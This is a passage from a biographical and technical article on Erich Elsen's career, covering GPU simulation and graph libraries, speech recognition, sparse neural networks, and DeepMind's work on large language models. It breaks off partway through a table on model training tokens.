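# Erich Elsen: career and research, from GPU computing to language models

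## Stanford and Royal Caliber: simulations and graphs on GPUs, to 2014

Erich Elsen is a computer scientist who works on running very large calculations quickly, at first simulations in physics and biology and later neural networks and language models. Elsen completed a doctorate at Stanford University in 2009 and then worked until about 2014 at Royal Caliber, a small consulting firm founded in 2011. Elsen's later employers were the Chinese internet company Baidu (from 2014), Google Brain (until about 2020), DeepMind (about 2020 to 2022), the startup Adept (from 2022), Amazon (from 2024) and the data and AI company Databricks. Several of these dates are approximate because they come from affiliations listed on papers, which can lag behind a change of job. The start at Databricks is the least certain; Lessie AI's *erich elsen*, an automatically compiled profile, lists the company among Elsen's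 employers. As a partial check on the other jobs, Patent Leaderboard's *Erich Konrad Elsen* counts 21 US patents up to September 2025, of which 13 belong to Google, four to Baidu USA and two to the music-recognition company Shazam.

### What a GPU does well

Most of this work depends on the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many data items at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to shade the pixels of computer games. Each pixel can be calculated independently, so the chip can work on hundreds of them together. To use the chip for something else, a programmer writes a kernel, a small program that the GPU applies to thousands of data items in parallel. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication, and one GFlops is a billion FLOPs per second.

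Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, is often the bottleneck rather than arithmetic. Adding two lists of a million numbers each takes a million additions but moves three million numbers, two million in and one million out, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices also moves about three million numbers, if the chip fetches each one only once. But every entry of the result is a sum of 1,000 products, so the multiplication takes about two billion FLOPs, or nearly 670 for each number moved.

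That ratio is why GPUs suit neural networks. A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They fill large matrices, and most of the network's running time goes to multiplying those matrices by batches of data.

### The Stanford doctorate and the N-body paper

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Erich Elsen* records a Stanford Ph.D. in 2009 with the thesis "Parallel Scientific Computation on Emerging Architectures" and Eric Darve as adviser. Academic Tree, another database of academic lineages, gives the same adviser and year. The degree probably came from the Department of Mechanical Engineering, where Darve worked, though neither database entry names a department. An old staff page, Stanford University's *Eric Darve*, lists Elsen as a current doctoral student working on streaming computing, graphics cards, fluid dynamics and domain-specific languages, all of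 which Elsen's Stanford papers cover.

The best documented of them is about the N-body problem, which is to work out how a set of bodies, such as stars under gravity or atoms in a protein, moves when each one acts on all the others. For more than two bodies, exact solutions are available only in special cases, so a simulation proceeds in small time steps. At each step it computes the force on every body from the current positions, which takes nearly all the work, and then moves each body slightly under that force.

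Elsen, Vishal and colleagues (2007), in *N-Body Simulations on GPUs*, did this by brute force. Their program takes one body, *i*, and sets its total force to zero. It reads the position of another body, *j*, works out the distance between the two and the force that follows from it, and adds that force to the total. It then moves on to the next *j* until it has gone through all of them. For gravity, the sum gives the acceleration of body *i*:

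$$\mathbf{a}_i = G\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{m_j\,(\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i)}{\left(|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i|^2 + \epsilon^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *m* is mass, **x** is position, and ε is a small number that keeps the result finite when two bodies come very close.

In a simulation of 10,000 bodies, each body exerts a force on the 9,999 others, which makes 99,990,000 interactions in every time step. Programs for ordinary processors (CPUs) halve this number with Newton's third law, since the force of *j* on *i* is the exact opposite of the force of *i* on *j*. The GPUs of the time had to compute each pair twice, because a kernel working on body *i* could write a result only in the place reserved for *i* and could not update the total for *j*. At the paper's count of 19 FLOPs per gravitational interaction, each step requires 1.9 billion FLOPs, which would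 take about a fiftieth of a second at the highest speed the team measured.

Brute force was a deliberate choice. In 2005 Elsen and a similar group had moved part of GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules, onto a GPU. That version used neighbor lists, which record the atoms near each atom so that the program can skip the distant ones. The GPU computed forces much faster than the CPU could build the lists, so building them became the bottleneck. For small systems, it was faster to compute the forces between every pair of atoms.

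The all-pairs calculation also needs little memory bandwidth. Positions do not change while the chip computes the forces, so the kernel can run for many values of *i* at once, and all those copies read the same *j* at about the same time. The chip fetches it from main memory once and then reads it from a small, fast cache. Elsen and colleagues tested this by lowering the clock speed of the graphics card's memory. The gravity kernel slowed only when main-memory bandwidth fell to about 2.1 gigabytes per second.

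The kernel reached full speed in its third version. The first, on an ATI X1900XTX graphics card, passed 40 GFlops and was limited by how many instructions the chip could issue. The second used the chip's four-way arithmetic to handle four *j* bodies at a time. This cut the instructions by a factor of about three, and cache bandwidth became the limit. In the third version, each copy of the kernel also handled four *i* bodies, so every *j* body it read contributed to four sums instead of one. The demand for data fell to a quarter and the speed rose to 94.3 GFlops, measured with 65,536 bodies. Below about 4,000 bodies, performance dropped sharply because there was too little parallel work to fill the chip. For those cases, the team split the loop over *j* into parts, ran them in parallel and added up the partial forces.

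The speedup over a CPU depends on the comparison. For plain gravity, the GPU computed interactions 35 times as fast as a 3.0 GHz Pentium 4 running specially tuned code. The factor was 15 when the program also computed the rate of change of the acceleration, which some methods in astronomy need. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of "more than 25 times". The comparison with GROMACS on a protein of 1,280 atoms would have mattered more to a biologist. The GPU simulated 140 nanoseconds of motion per day, while GROMACS on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 simulated 5.6 with all pairs and 18.2 when it ignored distant atoms. Users normally ran GROMACS the second way, so the gain over normal practice was nearly eightfold.

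The other rival was GRAPE, a family of Japanese chips with the gravitational force formula built into their circuits. In *A pilgrimage to gravity on GPUs*, a review of the field, Bédorf and Portegies Zwart (2012) credit these chips with a hundredfold speed-up over standard software and describe 2000 to 2006 as their era. The graphics card computed over twice as many gravitational interactions per second as the GRAPE-6A board could in theory, but only a little over half as many when the calculation included the force's rate of change. GRAPE was four times as power-efficient in this harder calculation and roughly equal in the simpler one. The graphics card cost $350 and delivered 22 times GRAPE-6A's performance per dollar in the simpler calculation and 6 times in the harder one. MDGRAPE-3, a sister board for simulating molecules, cost $16,000.

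These GPU figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, the only precision the card supported. Elsen and colleagues thought 32 bits were enough in many cases, "though certainly not all", and did not try to settle the question.

According to the review by Bédorf and Portegies Zwart, the first work of this kind was a 2004 proof of concept by Nyland and others. They date the Stanford implementation to 2006, around the same time as one by Portegies Zwart's own group. Programming a GPU was still awkward. The Stanford team used BrookGPU, a language that coauthors Mike Houston and Pat Hanrahan had helped create, which translated general calculations into graphics operations. In early 2007 the chip maker NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs directly, and most astronomers who moved from GRAPE to GPUs used it.

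The work had an immediate use in Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers. When the paper appeared, the project already had 550 GPUs, which supplied over 34 trillion floating-point operations per second. More than 150,000 Windows machines supplied 145 trillion, so one GPU did the work of roughly 60 average donated CPUs. The paper has six authors and no statement of their separate contributions. Elsen is listed first, as on the 2005 GROMACS work, which suggests a leading role in both.

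Elsen also worked on two other Stanford projects that used GPUs for fluid dynamics. In *Large calculation of the flow over a hypersonic vehicle using a GPU*, Elsen, LeGresley and Darve (2008) simulated the air around a vehicle flying at many times the speed of sound. They solved the compressible Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction, with realistic geometry. The calculations ran over 40 times as fast on an NVIDIA 8800GTX GPU as on an Intel Core 2 Duo for simple test shapes, and 20 times as fast for complex ones. Elsen was also seventh of thirteen authors on *Liszt* (DeVito, Joubert and colleagues, 2011), which describes a programming language for equations on a mesh, the grid of cells into which engineers divide a wing or an engine. According to Stanford University's project page, *Liszt*, a scientist can write a program once and run it on a cluster, a multiprocessor machine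 or a GPU. Elsen's share of the work on Liszt is not documented.

### Royal Caliber and VertexAPI2

Royal Caliber, a California firm, worked in scientific and accelerated computing. Inknowvation's *Company Profile* gives its founding year as 2011 and its size as five to nine people. It names two of them, Ahmet Karakas and Vishal Vaidyanathan, but does not identify either as a founder, so it is unclear whether Elsen helped found the firm. The profile also lists audio recognition among the firm's fields, which may explain the two Shazam patents.

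Elsen's documented work at Royal Caliber is VertexAPI2, a software library for analyzing large graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with connections between them, called edges, such as web pages and links or people and friendships. Royal Caliber's project description, *VertexAPI2*, names Elsen and Vaidyanathan as the developers, and John Owens and Yangzihao Wang of the University of California, Davis, as contributors. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work through XDATA, a program for analyzing very large data sets. Inknowvation's *A High-Level Operator Abstraction for GPU Graph Analytics* records that DARPA also paid the firm $99,939 in 2013 and $999,933 in 2015 through a small-business scheme, with Vaidyanathan as principal investigator.

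Vaidyanathan is very probably the "V. Vishal" who was second author of the N-body paper, which cites a 2006 study of protein folding by Jayachandran, Vishal and Pande. Owens, Wang and colleagues (2016) thanked "Vishal V, Erich Elsen, Guha Jayachandran" of the company Onu in *Gunrock*, a talk on graph software. The three names are unlikely to appear together by coincidence, but the identification remains an inference.

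Graphs are much harder on a GPU than stars are. In the N-body calculation every body has the same amount of work and all the copies of the kernel want the same data. In a graph, one vertex may have two neighbors and another a million, and the neighbors' data lie scattered across memory. The chip also does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory bandwidth usually sets the pace. (Elsen met the same difficulty later, in GPU kernels for sparse networks.)

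VertexAPI2 was meant to hide these problems behind a method called Gather-Apply-Scatter, which *PowerGraph* (Gonzalez, Low and colleagues, 2012) had introduced for clusters of ordinary computers. The programmer describes what a single vertex does in three phases, and the library carries out those phases for all the active vertices. In the gather phase, a vertex collects values from its neighbors and combines them, usually by adding. In the apply phase, it uses the result to compute its own new value. In the scatter phase, it sends the update along its edges and activates any neighbors that need to recompute.

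PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is a short example. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, and a page's new rank is 0.15 plus 0.85 times the total it receives. Suppose page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, and all three start with a rank of 1. One step runs as follows.

| Page | Gather | Apply | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
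| A | 1 from C | 0.15 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.000 | no change, so A wakes no one |
| B | 0.5 from A | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575 | rank has changed, so B wakes C |
| C | 0.5 from A and 1 from B, total 1.5 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.425 | rank has changed, so C wakes A |

In the next step, only the ranks of A and C need to be recomputed, and the process repeats until no rank changes by more than a small tolerance. The additions in the gather phase can be done in any order, so a GPU can spread them over many threads (parallel copies of the kernel).

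VertexAPI2 departed from the original scheme in its last phase. *Performance Characterization of High-Level Programming Models for GPU Graph Analytics* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes how the library flagged each vertex that had to run again, then packed the flagged vertices into a compact list called the frontier. The library also divided the work according to the frontier's size. When the frontier was small, each thread took one vertex and all its neighbors. When it was large, the library split the edges into equal portions so that a vertex with a million neighbors did not delay the others.

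In *VertexAPI2*, Elsen and Vaidyanathan (2014) reported up to ten times the speed of their previous version and, in some cases, performance comparable to "speed-of-light hand-coded algorithms", meaning programs that experts had written for one task and tuned to the hardware. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't establish typical performance. The code was unfinished, and Royal Caliber warned users against relying on it in production. On one older generation of NVIDIA cards, it failed with graphs of more than 8.3 million edges.

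Owens's group at Davis ran a fuller test. The group had spent eight weeks of the summer of 2013, at a DARPA XDATA camp, writing a single graph algorithm for the GPU by hand. They concluded that this approach was unsustainable and built a general library, Gunrock. Wu and colleagues compared it with VertexAPI2 and a third library, MapGraph, on an NVIDIA K40c. They were testing their own library, but two of the five authors, Owens and Wang, had also contributed to VertexAPI2, and the results were mixed.

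The three libraries performed about equally well on PageRank, where every vertex is active in every step. Gather-Apply-Scatter handles this kind of work best. VertexAPI2 also did well at breadth-first search on social networks. This search explores a graph outward from a starting point, and on a social network it finishes in about a dozen steps, the largest of which process millions of edges. VertexAPI2 did worse on road networks. A search of the US road map takes more than 6,000 steps, each with a small frontier, and VertexAPI2 launched 89,045 kernels to complete it, compared with 49,660 for Gunrock and 11 for a hand-written program. Each launch requires another round of reading from memory, writing back and waiting for all threads to finish.

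The gap was widest in finding connected components, the separate pieces of a graph. On the road map, VertexAPI2 needed 178,551 kernel launches and Gunrock needed 93. Most of that difference comes from the algorithm. Gather-Apply-Scatter lets a vertex deal only with its immediate neighbors, so information crosses the map one junction at a time. Gunrock's operations act on the frontier as a whole, which allowed it to use a method that jumps across many junctions at once. VertexAPI2 also used 1.27 to 2.4 times as much memory as Gunrock, partly because the Gather-Apply-Scatter libraries stored the graph twice, once by incoming and once by outgoing edges. This limited the size of the graphs VertexAPI2 could handle on a card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

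Wu and colleagues thanked Vaidyanathan and Elsen, their "Onu/Royal Caliber colleagues", for contributions and feedback. When the comparison appeared in October 2015, Elsen was working on speech recognition at Baidu.

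## Baidu and Google Brain: speech recognition and sparse networks, 2014 to 2020

Elsen joined Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab in September 2014. According to a speaker biography from the machine-learning conference MLconf, Elsen led the lab's high performance computing group, which worked on training neural networks across many processors and running the trained networks efficiently. Elsen also founded Royal Caliber, which developed the GPU version of Shazam's music-recognition engine, according to the same biography. That work probably accounts for the two Shazam patents.

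Andrew Ng was the lab's chief scientist and Adam Coates its research lead. Bryan Catanzaro was its first employee, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. Elsen's other colleagues there included Greg Diamos, Awni Hannun, Sharan Narang and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Patrick LeGresley, another colleague, had worked with Elsen on hypersonic flow at Stanford. In The Next Platform's *Baidu Looks to Next Generation Deep Learning Accelerators*, Elsen described a custom deep learning chip as the most attractive alternative to the processors then on sale.

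### Deep Speech 2

The lab used this computing work mainly for its speech recognizer. Older recognizers chained together many separately built parts, such as a pronunciation dictionary. Baidu replaced most of these parts with one recurrent network, which reads a recording one time step at a time, passes a summary to the next step and outputs letters. Elsen co-authored the first version, Deep Speech, in December 2014, and the second, which Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Speech 2*.

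In each training step, the network transcribes a batch of recordings and the program measures the error, or loss. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Elsen (2016), in the talk *Training Recurrent Neural Networks at Scale*, said that training one model took more than 10 exaFLOPs (10<sup>19</sup> operations). The lab got about 3 trillion operations per second from each GPU, a rate at which one GPU would need 39 days to do 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

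The lab shortened this by splitting each batch across GPUs. In its most common setup, eight GPUs each held a full copy of the network and processed 64 of the 512 recordings in a batch. The GPUs then summed their gradients, and every copy made the same update. No GPU started the next batch until all had finished. Some earlier large systems let processors send updates to a central copy without waiting for each other, which avoids delays but makes each run slightly different. Amodei and colleagues preferred the synchronous method because its results were reproducible, so an unexpected difference between two runs usually meant there was a bug.

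Adding the gradients means moving a lot of data, since each GPU's gradient takes up about 280 megabytes for a network with 70 million weights. The lab wrote its own version of ring all-reduce, in which the GPUs form a circle and each divides its gradient into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Every GPU sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values for that piece and passes the sum along. With eight GPUs, each holds the complete sum for one piece after seven passes, and seven more passes deliver the complete sums to every GPU. Each GPU sends 14 pieces of 35 megabytes, or 490 megabytes in total. Adding more GPUs barely increases this total, because the pieces shrink as the number of passes grows.

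On eight GPUs, this code took 41 minutes to combine gradients during one pass through the English data, compared with 13.6 hours for OpenMPI, a standard communication library. It made training 2.5 times as fast overall. The team also moved the loss calculation from the CPU to the GPU, which saved 95 minutes per pass in English. Baidu Research released the GPU loss code as Warp-CTC in January 2016. With 16 GPUs, the system sustained about 50 trillion operations per second, half the theoretical peak, and training took three to five days instead of the three to six weeks needed on one GPU.

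Faster training let the lab try more designs and use more data. The English system was trained on 11,940 hours of speech. Its error rate on ordinary recordings fell from 13.8% with a tenth of the data to 8.5% with all of it. The next table shows the percentage of words wrong on four public tests.

| Test | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 test) | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
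| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The human figures are based on the better of two transcriptions of each clip by online crowd workers. The network made fewer errors than the workers on clear read speech but almost twice as many on noisy speech. A Mandarin version used nearly the same design.

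*Deep Speech 2* lists its 34 authors alphabetically and doesn't specify what each contributed. Given the position at Baidu, Elsen probably played a large part in the systems work, but the only piece credited to Elsen alone is a November 2015 article for Baidu Research on the speed of GPU matrix libraries.

### Pruning during training

A network with tens of millions of weights was too large for the phones of the time. It also ran slowly for a single user, because the chip had to read every weight from memory at every time step, and memory bandwidth limited how fast it could do so. Pruning addresses both problems by setting most weights to zero, so the program does not need to store them or multiply by them.

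Earlier methods usually trained a network, pruned it and then trained it again, which could triple or quadruple the training time. Narang, Elsen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, pruned during the original training run instead. Each weight has a mask of 1 or 0 that multiplies it after every training step. Every 100 steps, the program raises a threshold ε and sets the mask to 0 for all weights whose absolute value is below it. The threshold rises slowly at first and then 1.5 to 2 times as fast. With the lower of those factors, and leaving out small rounding terms, it follows

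$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}\theta\,(t-t_0) & t_0\le t<t_1\\ \theta\,(t_1-t_0)+1.5\,\theta\,(t-t_1) & t_1\le t\le t_2\end{cases}$$

Here pruning starts at step *t*₀, speeds up at *t*₁ and stops at *t*₂. To set the slope θ, the team took an already trained network, found the magnitude that 90% of its weights fall below, and chose θ so that the threshold would reach that magnitude at *t*₂. In a run of 20 passes through the data, pruning starts after about one pass, speeds up after five and stops after ten. The threshold is at 35% of its final value after five passes, and the surviving weights have the second half of training to adjust. A pruned weight can return if later updates push it above the threshold.

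The team tested the method on the Deep Speech 2 network using 2,100 hours of English speech. The error rate in this table is measured in characters rather than words.

| Network | Units per layer | Nonzero weights | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,760 | 67 million | 10.67% |
| Dense, small | 704 | 11.6 million | 14.50% |
| Pruned | 1,760 | 8.3 million | 12.88% |
| Pruned | 2,560 | 11.1 million | 10.59% |
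| Pruned | 3,072 | 16.7 million | 10.25% |

Pruning the original network by 88% raised its error rate by about a fifth. But a wider network pruned to 11.1 million weights, a sixth as many as the original, performed slightly better than the original and far better than a dense network of its own size. It was still about 12% worse than the unpruned wide network, so the benefit of pruning was better accuracy for a given number of weights.

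At 95% sparsity, higher than in any of the accuracy tests, the reduction in data alone should have made the main matrix multiplication about 20 times as fast. It ran 2.8 times as fast for the 1,760-unit layer and 6.8 times as fast for a layer of a more complex type. Narang and colleagues blamed the shortfall on NVIDIA's library for sparse matrices, and Elsen returned to this problem three years later.

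Elsen had moved to Google Brain, Google's main deep-learning group at the time, according to a footnote in the April 2017 paper. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017), another paper from his Baidu years, appeared that October. It showed how to train networks mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly halving memory use with no loss of accuracy.

### WaveRNN: speech on a phone

At Google, Elsen applied pruning to the reverse problem, turning text into speech. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had built WaveNet, a network that produced very natural voices one audio sample at a time. High-quality sound needs 24,000 samples per second, and each depends on those before it, so the network must generate them one after another. WaveNet needed 60 matrix multiplications in sequence for each sample, and its best GPU kernel ran at about a third of real-time speed.

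In *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018) replaced WaveNet with WaveRNN, a recurrent network that needs only five matrix-vector products in sequence for each sample. Nal Kalchbrenner of DeepMind and Elsen are marked as equal contributors, and Elsen is the only one of the ten authors listed at Google Brain. An ordinary implementation generated only 1,600 samples per second, because it started a new kernel for each operation and read all three million weights from memory for each sample. Using a technique that Elsen, Diamos and others had developed at Baidu, the team wrote a single kernel that loads the weights into the chip's registers once and keeps them there. This raised the rate to 96,000 samples per second, four times real time.

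A phone processor has far less computing power and memory bandwidth, so the team pruned the network as well. They kept the number of nonzero weights fixed while making the layers larger. Listeners rated a dense network with 224 units at 3.73 out of 5. A 97.8% sparse network with 1,536 units and about the same number of nonzero weights scored 4.39. A somewhat larger sparse network scored 4.48, within the margin of error of WaveNet's 4.51.

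The phone version removed weights in blocks of 16, so the program could store one position per block instead of one per weight, and the processor could handle each block together. Kalchbrenner and colleagues estimated that it would produce 29,100 to 31,400 samples per second on a Snapdragon 835 phone chip, above the 24,000 needed for real time, but only 19,800 to 21,600 on the older Snapdragon 808. They timed the main operations and added up the results rather than timing a finished phone program, so these figures are upper limits. In direct comparisons, listeners slightly preferred the dense 896-unit network to the phone version.

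At Google, Elsen also co-wrote papers on music, including *Enabling Factorized Piano Music Modeling and Generation with the MAESTRO Dataset* (2018), which introduced 172 hours of piano recordings aligned with the notes played.

### The work with Trevor Gale

Between February 2019 and June 2020, Elsen published four papers on sparsity with Trevor Gale, who began as a trainee researcher at Google and then went to Stanford. All four list Elsen's affiliation as DeepMind. The WaveRNN paper still lists it as Google Brain in 2018, so Elsen probably moved to DeepMind between mid-2018 and February 2019, and the rough date of 2020 is at least a year too late.

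In the first of these papers, *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gale, Elsen and Hooker tested whether more sophisticated methods beat simply pruning the smallest weights. They ran over 4,000 experiments on a translation network and on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images. One rival method adds noise to the weights and removes those that tolerate the most. It did better than simple pruning on ResNet-50 at very high sparsity, but worse on translation at 80% sparsity and above. Another method, which penalizes the number of nonzero weights, failed completely on ResNet-50. Simple pruning gave comparable or better results in most cases and used fewer computing resources.

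Gale and colleagues also trained a network from scratch using only the connections left by pruning, but it never reached the accuracy of the pruned original. This was a serious limitation, because if good sparse networks can come only from dense ones, they can be no larger than the largest dense network researchers have the resources to train.

Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, got around this by letting the connections change during training. Their method, RigL (pronounced "wriggle"), starts with a random sparse network and trains it normally. Every 100 steps, it removes the active weights closest to zero in each layer and adds the same number of new connections where the gradient is largest. For an absent connection, the gradient shows how quickly the loss would fall if its weight moved away from zero. The number of connections replaced at step *t* in a layer of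 *N* weights with sparsity *s* is

$$k=\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right)(1-s)\,N$$

where α is the fraction replaced at the start, usually 0.3, and *T*<sub>end</sub> is the step at which replacement stops, about three quarters of the way through training.

For example, a layer of 100 weights at 90% sparsity has 10 active weights. At the start, the cosine is 1 and *k* is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the active weights are 0.91, −0.74, 0.62, −0.55, 0.48, 0.33, −0.27, 0.08, −0.05 and 0.02, an update runs as follows.

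1. RigL drops the three smallest in absolute value, 0.08, −0.05 and 0.02, which leaves seven.
2. It computes the gradient for the 93 inactive positions, including the three just dropped. Suppose the largest are −1.4 at position 17, 1.1 at position 58 and −0.9 at position 83.
3. It activates those three positions with a weight of zero, so adding them does not change the network's output. The layer again has 10 active weights.
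4. Ordinary training resumes. With a step size of 0.1 and the same gradients, the new weights become 0.14, −0.11 and 0.09.

The formula gives 1.5 replacements halfway to *T*<sub>end</sub> and none at the end. Computing a gradient for all 100 positions takes as much computation as in a dense network, but it happens only once in 100 steps, so the average computation per step stays close to that of a network with 10 weights.

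The main test was ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows training FLOPs relative to dense training.

| Method | Accuracy, 80% sparse | Training cost | Accuracy, 90% sparse | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 0.23 | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 0.23 | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Pruning | 75.6% | 0.56 | 73.9% | 0.51 |
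| Pruning, 1.5 times the steps | 76.5% | 0.84 | 75.2% | 0.76 |
| RigL, 5 times the steps | 76.6% | 1.14 | 75.7% | 0.52 |

The dense network scored 76.8%. At 90% sparsity, the long RigL run was more accurate than either pruning run and used about as much computation as the shorter one. At 80% sparsity, it only tied with the longer pruning run and needed more computation, so RigL's advantage depends on high sparsity. A variant that gives small layers a larger share of the connections reached 77.1% at 80% sparsity, slightly above the dense network, but needed twice as much computation as dense training.

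RigL did less well on text. On the task of predicting Wikipedia articles letter by letter, it beat the other methods that train sparse networks from the start but did not match pruning. *Reproducibility Report: Rigging the Lottery* (Sundar and Dwaraknath, 2021) independently confirmed that, on small images, RigL matches or slightly beats pruning when it trains for longer.

### Making sparse networks fast

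The computation figures in the table above are counts of operations, but with irregular sparsity a GPU may not save any time by doing fewer of them. Sparse matrices have the same drawbacks as the graphs that VertexAPI2 handled. Their data is scattered, and the work is uneven, in this case because the rows differ in length. The program must also look up the position of each nonzero weight. One response is to remove weights in regular blocks, as in the phone version of WaveRNN, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

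Elsen and Gale first answered the objection on phone processors. In *Fast Sparse ConvNets* (2019), Elsen, Dukhan and colleagues presented kernels that apply each nonzero weight to 16 positions in an image at once and keep the image data in the processor's fastest cache. The kernels ran at 40 to 90% of the dense rate of operations per second, but needed far fewer operations. On a Snapdragon 835, the dense network MobileNet took 125 milliseconds per image at 70.9% accuracy, while a wider sparse version took 58 milliseconds at 72.0%. Across the networks they tried, the speedup was 1.3 to 2.4 times.

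Sparse networks were harder to run efficiently on GPUs. Existing sparse kernels were designed for scientific problems, in which over 99% of a matrix is typically zero. In *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020), Gale, Zaharia and colleagues compared 3,012 matrices from sparse neural networks with 2,833 from science and engineering. The neural-network matrices had 13.4 times the proportion of nonzero values, and their row lengths varied 25 times less. The greater density lets threads reuse more of the data they fetch, and the more even rows make the work easier to divide among threads.

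Their kernel gives each group of threads a short strip of one output row. To even out the work, it sorts the rows by length, groups rows of similar length and starts with the longest, so that short rows fill the gaps at the end. In a test with very uneven rows, the kernel ran at 96.5% of its speed on perfectly even rows, compared with 47.5% without the sorting.

On an NVIDIA V100, the kernel was on average 3.58 times as fast as NVIDIA's sparse library. For one typical recurrent layer, it became faster than dense multiplication once 71% of the weights were zero, while NVIDIA's library needed about 98%. Pruned networks are commonly 70 to 95% sparse, so the break-even point moved from above that range to near its lower end.

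The gains for complete networks were smaller. A pruned MobileNet processed 2,537 images per second, 24% more than the 2,046 processed by a dense one with the same 73.8% accuracy. An image-generating Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, ran 2.09 times as fast and used 0.77 gigabytes of memory instead of 9.88. The Transformer's gains came from skipping some comparisons between parts of the input, not from pruning weights.

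Gale and colleagues measured the 71% figure in 32-bit arithmetic, and their kernels could not use the V100's dedicated matrix-multiplication circuits, which make dense 16-bit networks much faster. The objection therefore still partly holds, because although irregular sparsity can save time on a GPU, it has to compete with hardware built for dense matrices.

Unstructured sparsity was still an active research problem in 2025 and 2026. Evci and others had adapted RigL to produce more regular patterns, and Lasby, Golubeva and colleagues reported similar accuracy on ImageNet in *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity* (2023). The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) devotes a section to how sparse kernels perform on current processors, and *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) presents a new way to run sparse networks on GPUs without storing the zeros and masking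 them.

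## DeepMind: how large a language model should be, 2020 to 2022

At DeepMind, Elsen went from shrinking networks to helping build very large ones. A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Elsen co-authored four DeepMind papers on such models, published between December 2021 and March 2022. The best known is about whether a fixed amount of computing is better spent training a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more.

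### Gopher and Elsen's part in it

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) presented Gopher, a Transformer with 280 billion parameters, in *Scaling Language Models*. They trained it on 300 billion tokens of English web pages, books, news and code. They wanted to find out how a language model's size affects its performance, and they also regarded such models as a tool for developing safe AI. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. Size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and least with mathematics and logic.

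The paper lists who did what, so it is the best evidence of Elsen's role. It lists Elsen under hardware efficiency, low-precision training, sparse training, and "distillation and warm starting". (Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, and warm starting begins training from an existing network's weights.) Elsen comes first under sparse training, which continued the earlier work with Gale, but is not among the six people credited with designing the model and its training.

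The low-precision work dealt with a shortage of memory. Gopher's parameters and the running averages that the training method keeps for each one took up 2.5 terabytes. Each core of Google's TPU chips had 16 gigabytes, so the team had to spread the model over at least 160 cores. To save space, they stored the parameters in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Rounding to the nearest available number would mean that adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 had no effect. Gopher's program instead rounded at random, moving such a weight up to 1.0078 about 13% of the time and otherwise leaving it at 1, which is correct on average. Jordan Hoffmann, Trevor Cai and Elsen reported that random rounding still did not quite match mixed-precision training, the method from Elsen's Baidu years, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. DeepMind kept such a copy for its next large model,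 Chinchilla.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, described RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text so far. It had a twenty-fifth as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 but performed about as well on a varied collection of texts. Elsen probably helped direct the project, because he, Jack Rae and Laurent Sifre share a separate mark at the end of the author list, where senior authors usually appear.

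The papers support describing Elsen as a specialist in efficiency who had a senior role on RETRO. On the Chinchilla paper, Elsen is 19th of 22 authors and not one of the four marked as equal contributors. Elsen may have left to help found the startup Adept before that paper appeared, since most of Adept's founders left Google near the end of 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). Some later profiles go further and say that Elsen co-led the scaling of giant models at DeepMind. Adept similarly said at its launch that its founders included "the key individuals behind Google, DeepMind, and OpenAI's largest models", but the announcement did not name Elsen.

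### The advice before Chinchilla

A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave the tokens that actually came next. If it gives the right token a probability of one in four, the loss for that token is ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss follows a power law, falling by a constant percentage each time the model grows by a given factor. Their exponent for model size was 0.076, so with ample data a model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower. (The last author, Dario Amodei, had been Elsen's colleague at Baidu.) They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times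 as many tokens.

Most developers built larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. The last column of this table shows the number of tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
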